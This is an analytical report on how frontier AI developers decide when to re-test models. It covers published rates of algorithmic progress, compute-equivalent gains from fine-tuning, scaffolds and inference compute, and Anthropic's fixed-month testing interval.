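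The result also depends on the mix of tests. Ho and colleagues found that their scale underestimated Anthropic's Claude models on a coding benchmark and overestimated several of them on one that involves images. A model can therefore show a large gain in effective compute for coding and a small one for other tasks. In Anthropic's weighted mix of datasets, slow progress in other areas could hide rapid progress in a dangerous one.

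Automated tests can in principle detect gains from fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding, if testers include those techniques. In version 1.0, Anthropic's definition included fine-tuning, but the suggested measurement could not detect most of its benefits. The definition in version 2.2 excluded those benefits, although the measurement could have detected them.

### Published rates of algorithmic progress

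Outsiders can't run a company's private training recipes, so most of them estimate algorithmic progress from models that others have trained. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the research institute Epoch AI, uses published results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of English text. It starts with a scaling law in which loss falls as a model has more parameters, N, and more training data, D. It assumes that better algorithms make each parameter and piece of data more effective every year, and estimates by how much. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so multiplying the yearly gains in the effectiveness of N and D gives the yearly gain in effective compute.

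"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. A fourfold gain takes two halvings, so algorithms alone would trigger a fourfold re-testing rule after 9 to 29 months. Pooling the ten best of about 90 versions of the statistical model widened the interval for the halving time to 1.5 to 17.6 months.

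Anthropic cites this research for its estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 2.8 a year. Bengio and colleagues also cite a 2024 study for their range of 2 to 6 times a year. Both estimates therefore describe pre-training up to 2023 and exclude post-training.

Ho and colleagues (2024) were cautious about their own extrapolation. Their rate implies that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, but their data include no directly observed gain of even 10,000 times. Researchers also tended to adopt better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a 2025 critique by Whitfill argues that correcting for this might reduce the estimated total gain about tenfold.

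In their later study, Ho and colleagues (2025) used benchmark scores instead of loss. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and compared each model's position with its training compute. To separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, they estimated how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models for this, because the models within each generation share a recipe but differ in size. Capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural log of compute. At the frontier, the part of capability that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 units a year. The implied algorithmic gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

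The range around this figure is 1 to 50, mostly because Llama 2 gives a rate of about 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 about 20. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they estimated the value of compute from all models with known training compute, the rate fell to 2.7 times a year, the same as in the 2024 study. This method is biased towards low rates because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so it attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute.

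The two studies measure slightly different things. Benchmark scores for released models reflect post-training, and the best models since late 2024 have been trained to reason step by step. Some of the sixfold gain therefore probably comes from post-training progress, which Anthropic's rule counted in months.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of individual innovations in experiments, added a published figure for one they could not test, and extrapolated the results to the scale of 2023's models. They could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study. They suggest that the difference could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small innovations they did not test, or errors in their extrapolation.

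The table converts each published rate into the time that algorithms alone would need for a fourfold gain.

| Study | What it compares | Gain a year (range) | Time for a fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts | 2.7x (1.8x to 6.3x) | 17 months (9 to 29) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on separate innovations, extrapolated | 2.1x | 22 months |
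| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Most capable models, value of compute from Llama | 6x (1x to 50x) | 9 months (4 months to never) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models with the best algorithms, value of compute from Llama | 9x (3x to 40x) | 8 months (5 to 15) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Most capable models, value of compute from all models | 2.7x (1.1x to 6.5x) | 17 months (9 months to over 14 years) |
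| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Later models that match an earlier capability | About 10x (2x to 400x) | 7 months (3 to 24) |

Tadepalli's 2026 paper takes its rate of efficiency progress from this literature. He found that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten, which greatly affects forecasts. He simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or more human researchers. Research kept accelerating in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

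### Why the estimates disagree

One reason is the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The algorithmic efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when the same models are compared with ordinary Transformers.

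A re-testing rule avoids the worst of this problem if it uses a recent baseline, as Anthropic's later rule did. But published rates are then a poor guide to how fast A will grow between tests, because they are often measured against methods from 2012.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on the target level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated how quickly the compute needed to classify images was falling. It halved every 7.7 months for models that classify 60% of images correctly, and every 0.67 months, or about 20 days, for models that reach 88%, which was close to the best at the time. A fourfold gain takes more than 15 months at the first rate and about six weeks at the second. The second rate is probably so fast because few models had reached that level.

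Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain they could explain, measured in logarithms, to two innovations that help more as training runs grow. The larger was the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and the other was a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Early research favoured bigger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that model size and data should grow equally. The two ways of dividing compute are about equally efficient in small runs, but the newer one is better in large runs. At small scales, all the innovations of the decade together gave less than a 100-fold gain.

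This is a problem for the standard method, which measures recipes on small models. A developer could find a modest gain from a new recipe on a small model, then get a much larger one in the full training run. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse at small scale but better at large scale. However, they extrapolated to large scales from very small models and did not study innovations after 2023. Ho and colleagues (2025) wanted to check whether progress depends on scale but did not have enough data.

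A developer can reduce the risk by tracking the full-sized model during training, as Anthropic planned to do. But the developer learns about the extra gain only after the expensive run has begun. To express that gain as a multiple, the developer also has to extrapolate the old recipe's curve to a scale at which it may never have used that recipe.

Estimates also depend on whether researchers measure catch-up or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute that a later developer needs to match an existing model. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models beyond what their extra compute explains. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated catch-up progress directly by finding later models that reached the same capability with less compute. The annual reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and they considered the method quite unreliable. In one of their examples,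 GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that reduction repeated every month, it would compound to more than 200 million-fold a year.

Catching up can be faster because a follower can use what the leader has already made, for example by distilling a stronger model. The compute used to train the teacher is not counted in the student's total, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, but companies often don't disclose whether a model is distilled. For a developer at the frontier, the rate of frontier progress is the better guide to when its next test is due. A developer that is catching up may pass through several fourfold steps in the time the leader takes to pass through one.

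### Whether a rough estimate is good enough

Developers measure A privately and should be able to do so more accurately than outsiders, because they know their own training compute, can train both recipes on the same data, and do not have to use a slope estimated from Llama models. Their error should therefore be smaller than the published ranges suggest, although the problems of scale, reference and choice of test remain.

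But outsiders cannot check the result. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability reports and its plans for future assessments, but its list of disclosures did not mention figures for effective compute. It also promised a third-party review about once a year, focused on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had compared a new model with the fourfold step without confirming that the estimate was right. A low estimate also saves the company a round of testing, so even honest researchers might accept one too easily.

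While training compute is growing quickly, a re-testing trigger does not need a precise estimate of effective compute. The developer only has to know whether effective compute has grown enough to require a re-test, and the known growth in training compute accounts for much of that increase. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with algorithmic gains of 2 to 6 times a year, this makes effective compute quadruple in five to seven months, so a developer that used any rate in that range would be wrong by about two months at most. Even with the wider range of 1 to 50 times a year, the interval would be between three and ten months.

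The reply is much weaker if algorithms become the main source of progress. If training compute stays constant, the same fourfold increase in effective compute takes 9 to 29 months by the 2024 estimate. By the main 2025 estimate, it could take as little as four months or never happen. Growth in effective compute then depends entirely on A, the uncertain factor, and the developer can't use a reliable count of operations to track it. If the developer underestimated A, more progress would occur before the next test.

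Past averages would be least useful if the rate of progress changed. Ho and colleagues (2025) tested on simulated data how quickly their method would notice that capabilities had begun to improve twice as fast. With moderate noise, it took two to three months to detect the change when all models sped up together. But when nothing had changed, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, not to prove them. On real data, they found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just under their twofold threshold.

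## Gains from fine-tuning, tools, scaffolding and inference compute

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency mostly describe pre-training, but developers now get much of their progress from improving models after pre-training. Fine-tuning, tools or better prompts can raise a benchmark score as much as a training run five or twenty times larger would, usually for less than 1% of the original training compute. These gains leave the total almost unchanged under a re-testing rule that counts only FLOP. Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute would have included gains from better fine-tuning but not from better tools, prompts or scaffolds, and its 2025 definition would have included none of these gains.

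### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test and a ten-point gain on a general knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an enhancement on a given benchmark. In principle, researchers calculate it in four steps:

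1. Train a model with compute C, as efficiently as possible, and measure its performance, p.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results for small models that beat larger ones thanks to an enhancement. Each such result gives a lower bound on C′/C. They ran no new experiments.

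One of their cases is a 2021 study by Cobbe and colleagues, who fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on 7,500 mathematical word problems. They also trained a "verifier", a copy of the model that predicts whether a proposed solution is correct. At test time, the original model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest. A model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

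Training the verifier added about 0.05% to the compute used in pre-training. The verifier processed 7,500 problems with 100 solutions each, at about 200 tokens per solution, or 150 million tokens in all, compared with 300 billion in pre-training. Under a rule based on FLOP, this would have counted as growth by a factor of 1.0005, but the compute-equivalent gain was large enough to trigger a 2x, 4x or 6x rule. The main increase in compute came at inference, because writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much compute as writing one.

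Where no suitable pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. In a later study of verifiers, a model with 200 times more compute scored 20 percentage points higher, and a better way of training the verifier added 8 points. The better training method was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8. The same assumption can give implausible results. For Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on scientific papers, it implied that fine-tuning and majority voting, in which the model submits its most common answer, were together equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues considered some of their Minerva estimates implausibly high.

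### What each kind of enhancement changes and costs

Davidson and colleagues examined fourteen enhancements and found that most had a compute-equivalent gain above 5 and many above 20. One-time fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The increase in inference compute ranged from none to about 100-fold or more. The table lists some of the enhancements.

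| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers (Orca) | About 10 | About 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles the model wrote itself | Over 22 in coding | About 0.04% | 1 |
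| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 in mathematics and factual questions, none in translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 in coding | None | About 80 |
| Verifier that chooses among 100 solutions | Over 26 in mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 |

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it adds some training compute. Minerva's developers fine-tuned PaLM models on 118 gigabytes of papers, cleaned in a way that preserved mathematical notation. Their 8-billion-parameter model then beat the ordinary 540-billion-parameter PaLM on two difficult benchmarks. This enhancement added the most compute of any in the table, but it raised total FLOP by a factor of only 1.1. A developer using Anthropic's 2023 definition should have included the gain, provided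 its tests contained enough mathematics to detect it.

Developers usually fine-tune a model to use external tools. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, learned to use a web browser from about 6,200 human demonstrations, which used about 0.01% of GPT-3's original training compute. Testing only the pretrained model would miss this kind of gain. Connecting the system to a better search engine may improve it further without changing the model or its training compute.

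Prompting changes only the text a model receives, so no count of training compute includes its gains, although a developer would see them if it used the better prompts in its tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated that asking PaLM for step-by-step reasoning improved its performance on some mathematics tests about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute. They warned that this estimate was too high because the largest PaLM had received too little training for its size, and they found smaller gains with newer models.

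The method is hardest to apply to scaffolds. A model without scaffolding cannot run code or browse the web, however much compute went into training it. If no amount of extra training would match the scaffolded system, C′ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no compute-equivalent gain for several agents, including one that planned and carried out chemical syntheses with laboratory equipment. They suggested comparing scaffolds with each other instead, but found little data for that. A re-testing rule based on effective compute thus has no natural unit for the enhancements that turn a model into an autonomous agent.

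Even when an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain can be measured, the result depends on the benchmark. Researchers who publish an enhancement may choose tests on which it does well, and a test can also show a high gain because extra training compute does little to improve scores on it. A developer that uses a broad mix of tests would get a much smaller figure. Suppose a tool is equivalent to a twentyfold increase in training compute on half of the tests and has no effect on the rest. The overall gain, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is the square root of 20, or about 4.5, which would trigger a fourfold rule but not a sixfold one. If the tool helps on only a quarter of the tests, the overall gain is about 2.1.

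Developers can't calculate the combined gain from different enhancements by multiplying their separate gains. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish when several enhancements help with the same task, but few studies reported both separate and combined results. Model size matters too, because step-by-step prompting helped larger models more than smaller ones.

### What researchers have measured since

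The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers get from a model and what a more capable effort could get. METR (2024) measured how much post-training and scaffolding changed GPT-4's results on 195 tasks in programming, system administration, research and other areas. The raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% with a simple scaffold. After OpenAI's post-training, the June 2023 version succeeded on 30% with the same scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

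METR found that OpenAI's post-training gave about the same gain as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so OpenAI's post-training was very roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute on these tasks. That figure is probably too high, because METR spent only a day or two trying to get good results from the raw model. METR also chose some of the task groups because a later version of GPT-4 could solve part of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents.

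Other weaknesses lower the estimate of the remaining gap. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, without access to the weights, and had not tried many obvious techniques. It expected that substantial improvement was still possible. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a modest effort adds little to a model whose developer has already fine-tuned it well.

*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* builds on the 2023 survey and tries to predict how compute-equivalent gains will grow, which is the kind of forecast a developer needs to set a safety buffer. It was published as context for planned experiments, with a warning that it contained a lot of guesswork.

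Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a more recent estimate, for reasoning models. It reports that until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more post-training compute effectively, by teaching models to reason at length. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, but calls this a rough figure that is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

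In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training can now get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The new model costs about 9% more than one with the same pre-training and only the traditional $200,000 of post-training, but the performance gain is equivalent to roughly ten times as much pre-training. A rule based on FLOP would not require a re-test at a threshold of 2x, 4x or 6x, while a rule that credited post-training at its full value would require one at all three.

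This mismatch may shrink as post-training uses more compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, post-training would match pre-training after eight months, and total compute would have doubled. After that, any large increase in post-training would show up in an ordinary count of FLOP. Epoch AI therefore expected the fast growth to last not much more than a year. Improvements in method, prompts and scaffolds that need little compute would still leave the count unchanged.

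### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, did better than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI nonetheless probably used less compute in GPT-5's final training run, although the exact numbers are uncertain. OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because it faced strong competition and lacked the time, data and spare compute to apply the new techniques at GPT-4.5's scale.

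Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the commercial pressure behind this choice. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Each earlier GPT generation had been about 100 times larger than the one before.

If OpenAI had compared the two training runs by FLOP, the ratio would have been below one, so no multiple would have triggered a test. A count limited to pre-training would probably have given the same result, unless OpenAI had also found a much more efficient pre-training recipe. A count based on the finished models' performance would have shown growth in coding and search, but Epoch AI does not estimate how much, so it is unclear whether it would have reached even 2x. OpenAI had already dropped its twofold threshold that April, and its new rule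 covered GPT-5 because the company planned to release it.

GPT-5 was one of several such cases. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. A rule that triggered re-testing at four or six times GPT-4's training FLOP would have missed all of those models.

The count also depends on which compute a developer includes. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that experiments took up most of the company's compute in 2024. The FLOP count of a final training run excludes these experiments. If a large model writes training data for a smaller one, the developer must also decide whether to count the large model's training.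 These decisions can change the total by more than a factor of two, so two developers with the same rule could reach different conclusions about the same model.

### One model with two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own context-management features. Both scores came from the same model on the same day. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency were identical, so effective compute had not grown, and no re-testing threshold based on its growth would have triggered a new test.

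ARC Prize took each figure from the best-scoring reasoning setting, but the gap exists at every setting. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the better one. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra without reasoning in the better harness beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the standard one by 34 points. On games that both set-ups solved, the better harness also used 49% fewer tokens.

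Nobody can express this gap as a compute-equivalent gain, because that would require testing versions of Astra trained with less and more compute, all with the standard harness. The gain may also not reflect progress. OpenAI says it uses the same two features, retained reasoning and summaries of long conversations, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, so people who used those products already had the stronger system. The low score for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, therefore came from weak elicitation, and testing the model as deployed would have avoided the mistake.

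### Outside scaffolds on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that reached 72.9% on the benchmark's non-public tasks, the highest verified score at the time. Johan Land, an independent researcher, built it by combining GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, without training a model himself.

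His system asks the models for up to 29 independent solutions to each puzzle. Some attempts work from text, some from an image of the grids, and others by writing and running code. If the early attempts agree, the system skips the more expensive ones. Three language models then act as judges, reading all the attempts and their reasoning together and choosing the best two answers. Land found this better than a majority vote, because on the hardest puzzles often only a few attempts produce the correct answer. On the public tasks, the judges solved seven more cases than a vote would have and accounted for 13% of the total cost.

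The models scored much lower on their own. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives 52.9% for GPT-5.2 at its extra-high reasoning setting, at $1.90 per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) reports 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20, and 31% for Gemini 3 Pro, at $0.81. Land lists Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%, but that appears to be its score inside another outside scaffold, built by the company Poetiq, at about $31 per puzzle. Land's system scored 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2 alone but cost $38.99 per puzzle, about twenty times as much.

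Land's work did not change the effective compute of any of the three models, so it would not have triggered a re-test under any of the multiples. It is also unclear whose rule should apply. Each company's policy covers its own models, and a company that tests only its own model would not learn what that model can do when combined with two competitors' models.

The table compares the cases.

| Case | Change in training compute | Gain in performance | Rule based on FLOP | Rule based on tests of the finished system |
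|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning post-training, in Epoch AI's illustration | About 1.1x | Equivalent to about 10x more pre-training | No test at 2x, 4x or 6x | Test at all three, if the rule includes post-training |
| GPT-5 after GPT-4.5 | Probably below 1x | Better at coding, search and other tasks | No test at 2x, 4x or 6x | Unclear, because the gain has no published compute equivalent |
| GPT-6 Astra, two harnesses | None | 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | No test at 2x, 4x or 6x | Higher score, but no compute equivalent |
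| Land's system, compared with GPT-5.2 alone | None | 52.9% to 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 | No test at 2x, 4x or 6x | Higher score, but no compute equivalent |

### Inference compute and the user's budget

In the cases above, part of the gain comes from using more computation on each answer. Inference compute is a separate problem from fine-tuning or tools, because a user can increase it without changing the model or its software. A developer can fine-tune a model, test it again and record the new score, but no single score describes the model if the score depends on how much compute the user applies.

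*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 reached 75% at $200 per task and 88% at over $1,000 per task. The model's effective compute was the same at both prices. If a developer had set a capability threshold at 80%, the model would have been below it for a user spending $200 per task and above it for one spending over $1,000.

Inference can sometimes replace a great deal of training. Davidson and colleagues compared versions of AlphaCode, a system that writes many candidate programs and submits a few of them. A model with 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidates beat one with about 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand, even though the larger model had used about 100 times as much training compute. Generating that many candidates is expensive for a service with millions of users, but an attacker may need to solve only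 one problem.

Scores typically level off as a model's reasoning time increases, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. If they level off at a budget that testers can afford, a developer could test at that budget and treat the result as the model's limit. This seemed practical in 2024, when METR's agents had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens on a task. But the UK's AI Security Institute has since found that recent models benefit from much larger budgets. The point at which more tokens stop helping can therefore change between model generations, so a developer needs to check it again each time.

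Cost is also an unreliable measure of the budget. With the standard harness, Astra's run without reasoning cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%, while its run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%. A useful test result would include the harness, the token budget and how the score changes as the budget grows. Each threshold would then need to specify the budget at which it applies. Otherwise, cheaper computation could let a realistic attacker cross the threshold without triggering the developer's rule.

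### Gains that outsiders make after release

Davidson and colleagues estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, which few organisations can afford. At that price, an enhancement that takes 0.01% as much compute would cost $5,000, and one that takes 1% would cost $500,000. Many more people can therefore improve a frontier model than can train one. Land's system, which he built with the help of AI tools, is a recent example.

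Outside developers can also apply their scaffolds to new models quickly. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq's scaffold raised GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-2 to 75%, though the result had not yet been officially tested on the non-public puzzles. Poetiq said the model needed no special training or adjustments. ARC Prize expected such general improvements to reach the companies' own products eventually, so an outside scaffold can give an early view of what a developer's next system will do.

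A developer that offers its model only through its own service can look for such gains. Davidson and colleagues suggested monitoring what customers send and receive, limiting access and blocking risky uses. These measures don't work once the weights are public or stolen. Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, through models that people can run on their own computers. A developer of such a model can retest it after a better scaffold appears, but cannot withdraw it if the results are bad.

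*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that improved scaffolding can call for new safeguards even if the model's own capabilities stay constant.

### How much strong elicitation can anticipate

The best defence of compute-based rules is that they only have to detect new pre-training gains, because the developer is supposed to apply good fine-tuning, tools and scaffolds during the test itself. The result should then already include most of what others could add before the next test. METR's evaluation guide advises on estimating a model's abilities despite elicitation gaps, and METR's example protocol adds a safety margin for later enhancements.

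METR's GPT-4 experiment supports this defence for its time, because METR's further work added only 8 points once OpenAI had fine-tuned the model. The ARC-AGI-3 case partly supports it, since testers could have used the features OpenAI already offered. Strong elicitation would also have included reasoning post-training for any model tested after the technique became known.

A developer that did its best to elicit a model's capabilities in mid-2024 could not have used a technique that researchers found that September. If its next test depended on a fourfold increase in FLOP, it could have added reasoning post-training, worth perhaps a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, without triggering that test. Thorough elicitation during testing is therefore enough only if new techniques are rare or their gains are small compared with the safety buffer, and at least one recent technique gave a large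 gain for little compute.

A second defence is that gains on benchmarks may not carry over to dangerous tasks. The Decoder notes that an observer raised this objection to Poetiq's scaffold, and ARC Prize found that the scaffolds of late 2025 were specific to one domain. Benchmark scores may also overstate what models can do. While testing Gemini 3, ARC Prize saw it use the benchmark's colour scheme correctly although the prompt had not mentioned it, which suggests that it had seen many such puzzles in training.

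According to ARC Prize, current reasoning systems can reliably automate a task if the model has enough knowledge of the subject and the task provides feedback that the system can check. Cyberattacks meet the second condition better than biological experiments do. An AI system attacking a computer can immediately check whether it has gained access and try again, but one designing a biological experiment usually can't check the result without a laboratory. I therefore expect scaffolds and extra inference to improve performance more in cybersecurity than in biology. The AI Security Institute's results with larger token budgets fit the cybersecurity part of that prediction.

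There is still little direct evidence on dangerous tasks. Only two of METR's 195 tasks were in cybersecurity, and METR did not design the set to test dangerous capabilities. It warned that the elicitation gap could be larger for dangerous abilities, because OpenAI had probably optimised its models less for those tasks, leaving more room for easy improvements.

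## Months of fine-tuning as a measure of progress

A developer cannot add up its gains from fine-tuning, tools and scaffolds, because each gain's compute equivalent depends on the benchmark, and some gains have no compute equivalent. It can instead assume a fixed amount of improvement each month, as Anthropic did from 2023 until February 2026, but this works well only if progress is steady. On one broad index, the industry's best models improved at a fairly steady rate in 2025 and 2026. Individual companies' models improved unevenly, and cyber abilities advanced faster than earlier trends had predicted.

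### Why Anthropic counted months

Anthropic's later policy measured fine-tuning and other elicitation gains in calendar time because the company had no metric for their effect. Anthropic described combining such improvements into one overall metric as ongoing research.

The six months also affected how Anthropic judged each test result. The company left some headroom because a model could gain abilities before the next round if customers modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or if someone stole and improved it. Each full assessment included informal forecasts of these gains, which Anthropic called very difficult to estimate. If progress sped up unexpectedly, the next test would come too late and the headroom would be too small.

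### Three months or six

One round of Anthropic's evaluations ran three days past the original three-month limit. Anthropic said the delay improved the evaluations because its teams had time to refine their elicitation. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

Good tests take time to build as well as to run. In May 2024, Anthropic described realistic virtual environments for testing agents as among the most engineering-intensive evaluations, because they need secure infrastructure and people to review what the model does online. The company later aimed to finish each full assessment within about a month. That would take up a third of a three-month testing interval but a sixth of a six-month one, so the longer interval leaves more time to improve the tests.

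A longer interval allows more progress between tests. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements were worth a factor of 3 a year, which is about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. The extra three months therefore allowed another factor of 1.3. Weak elicitation could easily underestimate a model by more than that. Some of Anthropic's evaluations that year had left out step-by-step prompting, which Davidson and colleagues had estimated to be worth a factor of more than 9 on many tests. Even if the true figure was only 3, a test without it underestimated the model by more than the extra three months of progress.

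On these numbers, Anthropic was right to choose better tests over more frequent ones, but most of the benefit comes only once. After a company has made basic elicitation routine, as Anthropic said it was doing, the extra months between tests still allow more progress and may add little to the tests' quality.

### Whether six months always brings the same progress

A six-month rule assumes that any six months bring roughly the same amount of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is one way to check this. Epoch AI reports that the record score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The table uses Epoch AI's data to show how much the best score rose in each half-year, for the whole industry and for three companies.

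| Best model from | January to June 2025 | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any company | 4.8 points | 7.6 points | 7.4 points |
| OpenAI | 4.8 points | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Anthropic | 8.7 points | 7.0 points | 12.5 points |
| Google DeepMind | 10.7 points | 7.2 points | 1.6 points |

The first row is consistent with a steady pace. The slow start to 2025 may just reflect when models were released, because half-years that begin in early February and early August give gains of 7.3, 6.2 and 6.3 points. The scores are also uncertain by two or three points either way, so a single half-year of the index could not reveal a 50% increase in pace.

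The other rows are much less even. Anthropic's best score rose almost twice as much in the first half of 2026 as in the half-year before, while Google DeepMind's progress nearly stopped. The industry's record looks smooth partly because different companies set it at different times. A safety policy covers only one company's models, so only that company's pace matters for its re-testing interval.

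Some of the variation again comes from release dates. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, twelve days after Claude Opus 4.8, and it scored almost five points higher. The index also combines gains from pre-training, which Anthropic's calendar rule was not meant to track, with other gains.

The steady-pace assumption has already failed once for the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. That October, Anthropic doubled its testing interval from three months to six. Three months at the old pace bring 2 points of progress, and six months at the new pace bring 7.5, so the progress that could accumulate between scheduled tests almost quadrupled within a year. About half of that increase came from the change in pace, which would have been hard to see at the time.

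Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether the change was a single step or the start of a continuing acceleration. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checks how well each predicts later data. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Some curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so the data do not rule out a gradual acceleration. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

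If the pair of straight lines is right, progress was steady on each side of the break, and a company could have set a sensible re-testing interval for either period, but it would have needed a different one for each.

### Measures closer to dangerous abilities

The three measures that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch AI warns that other tasks may not have improved as fast. The index is therefore weak evidence of progress in biology, one of the main areas Anthropic's rule covered.

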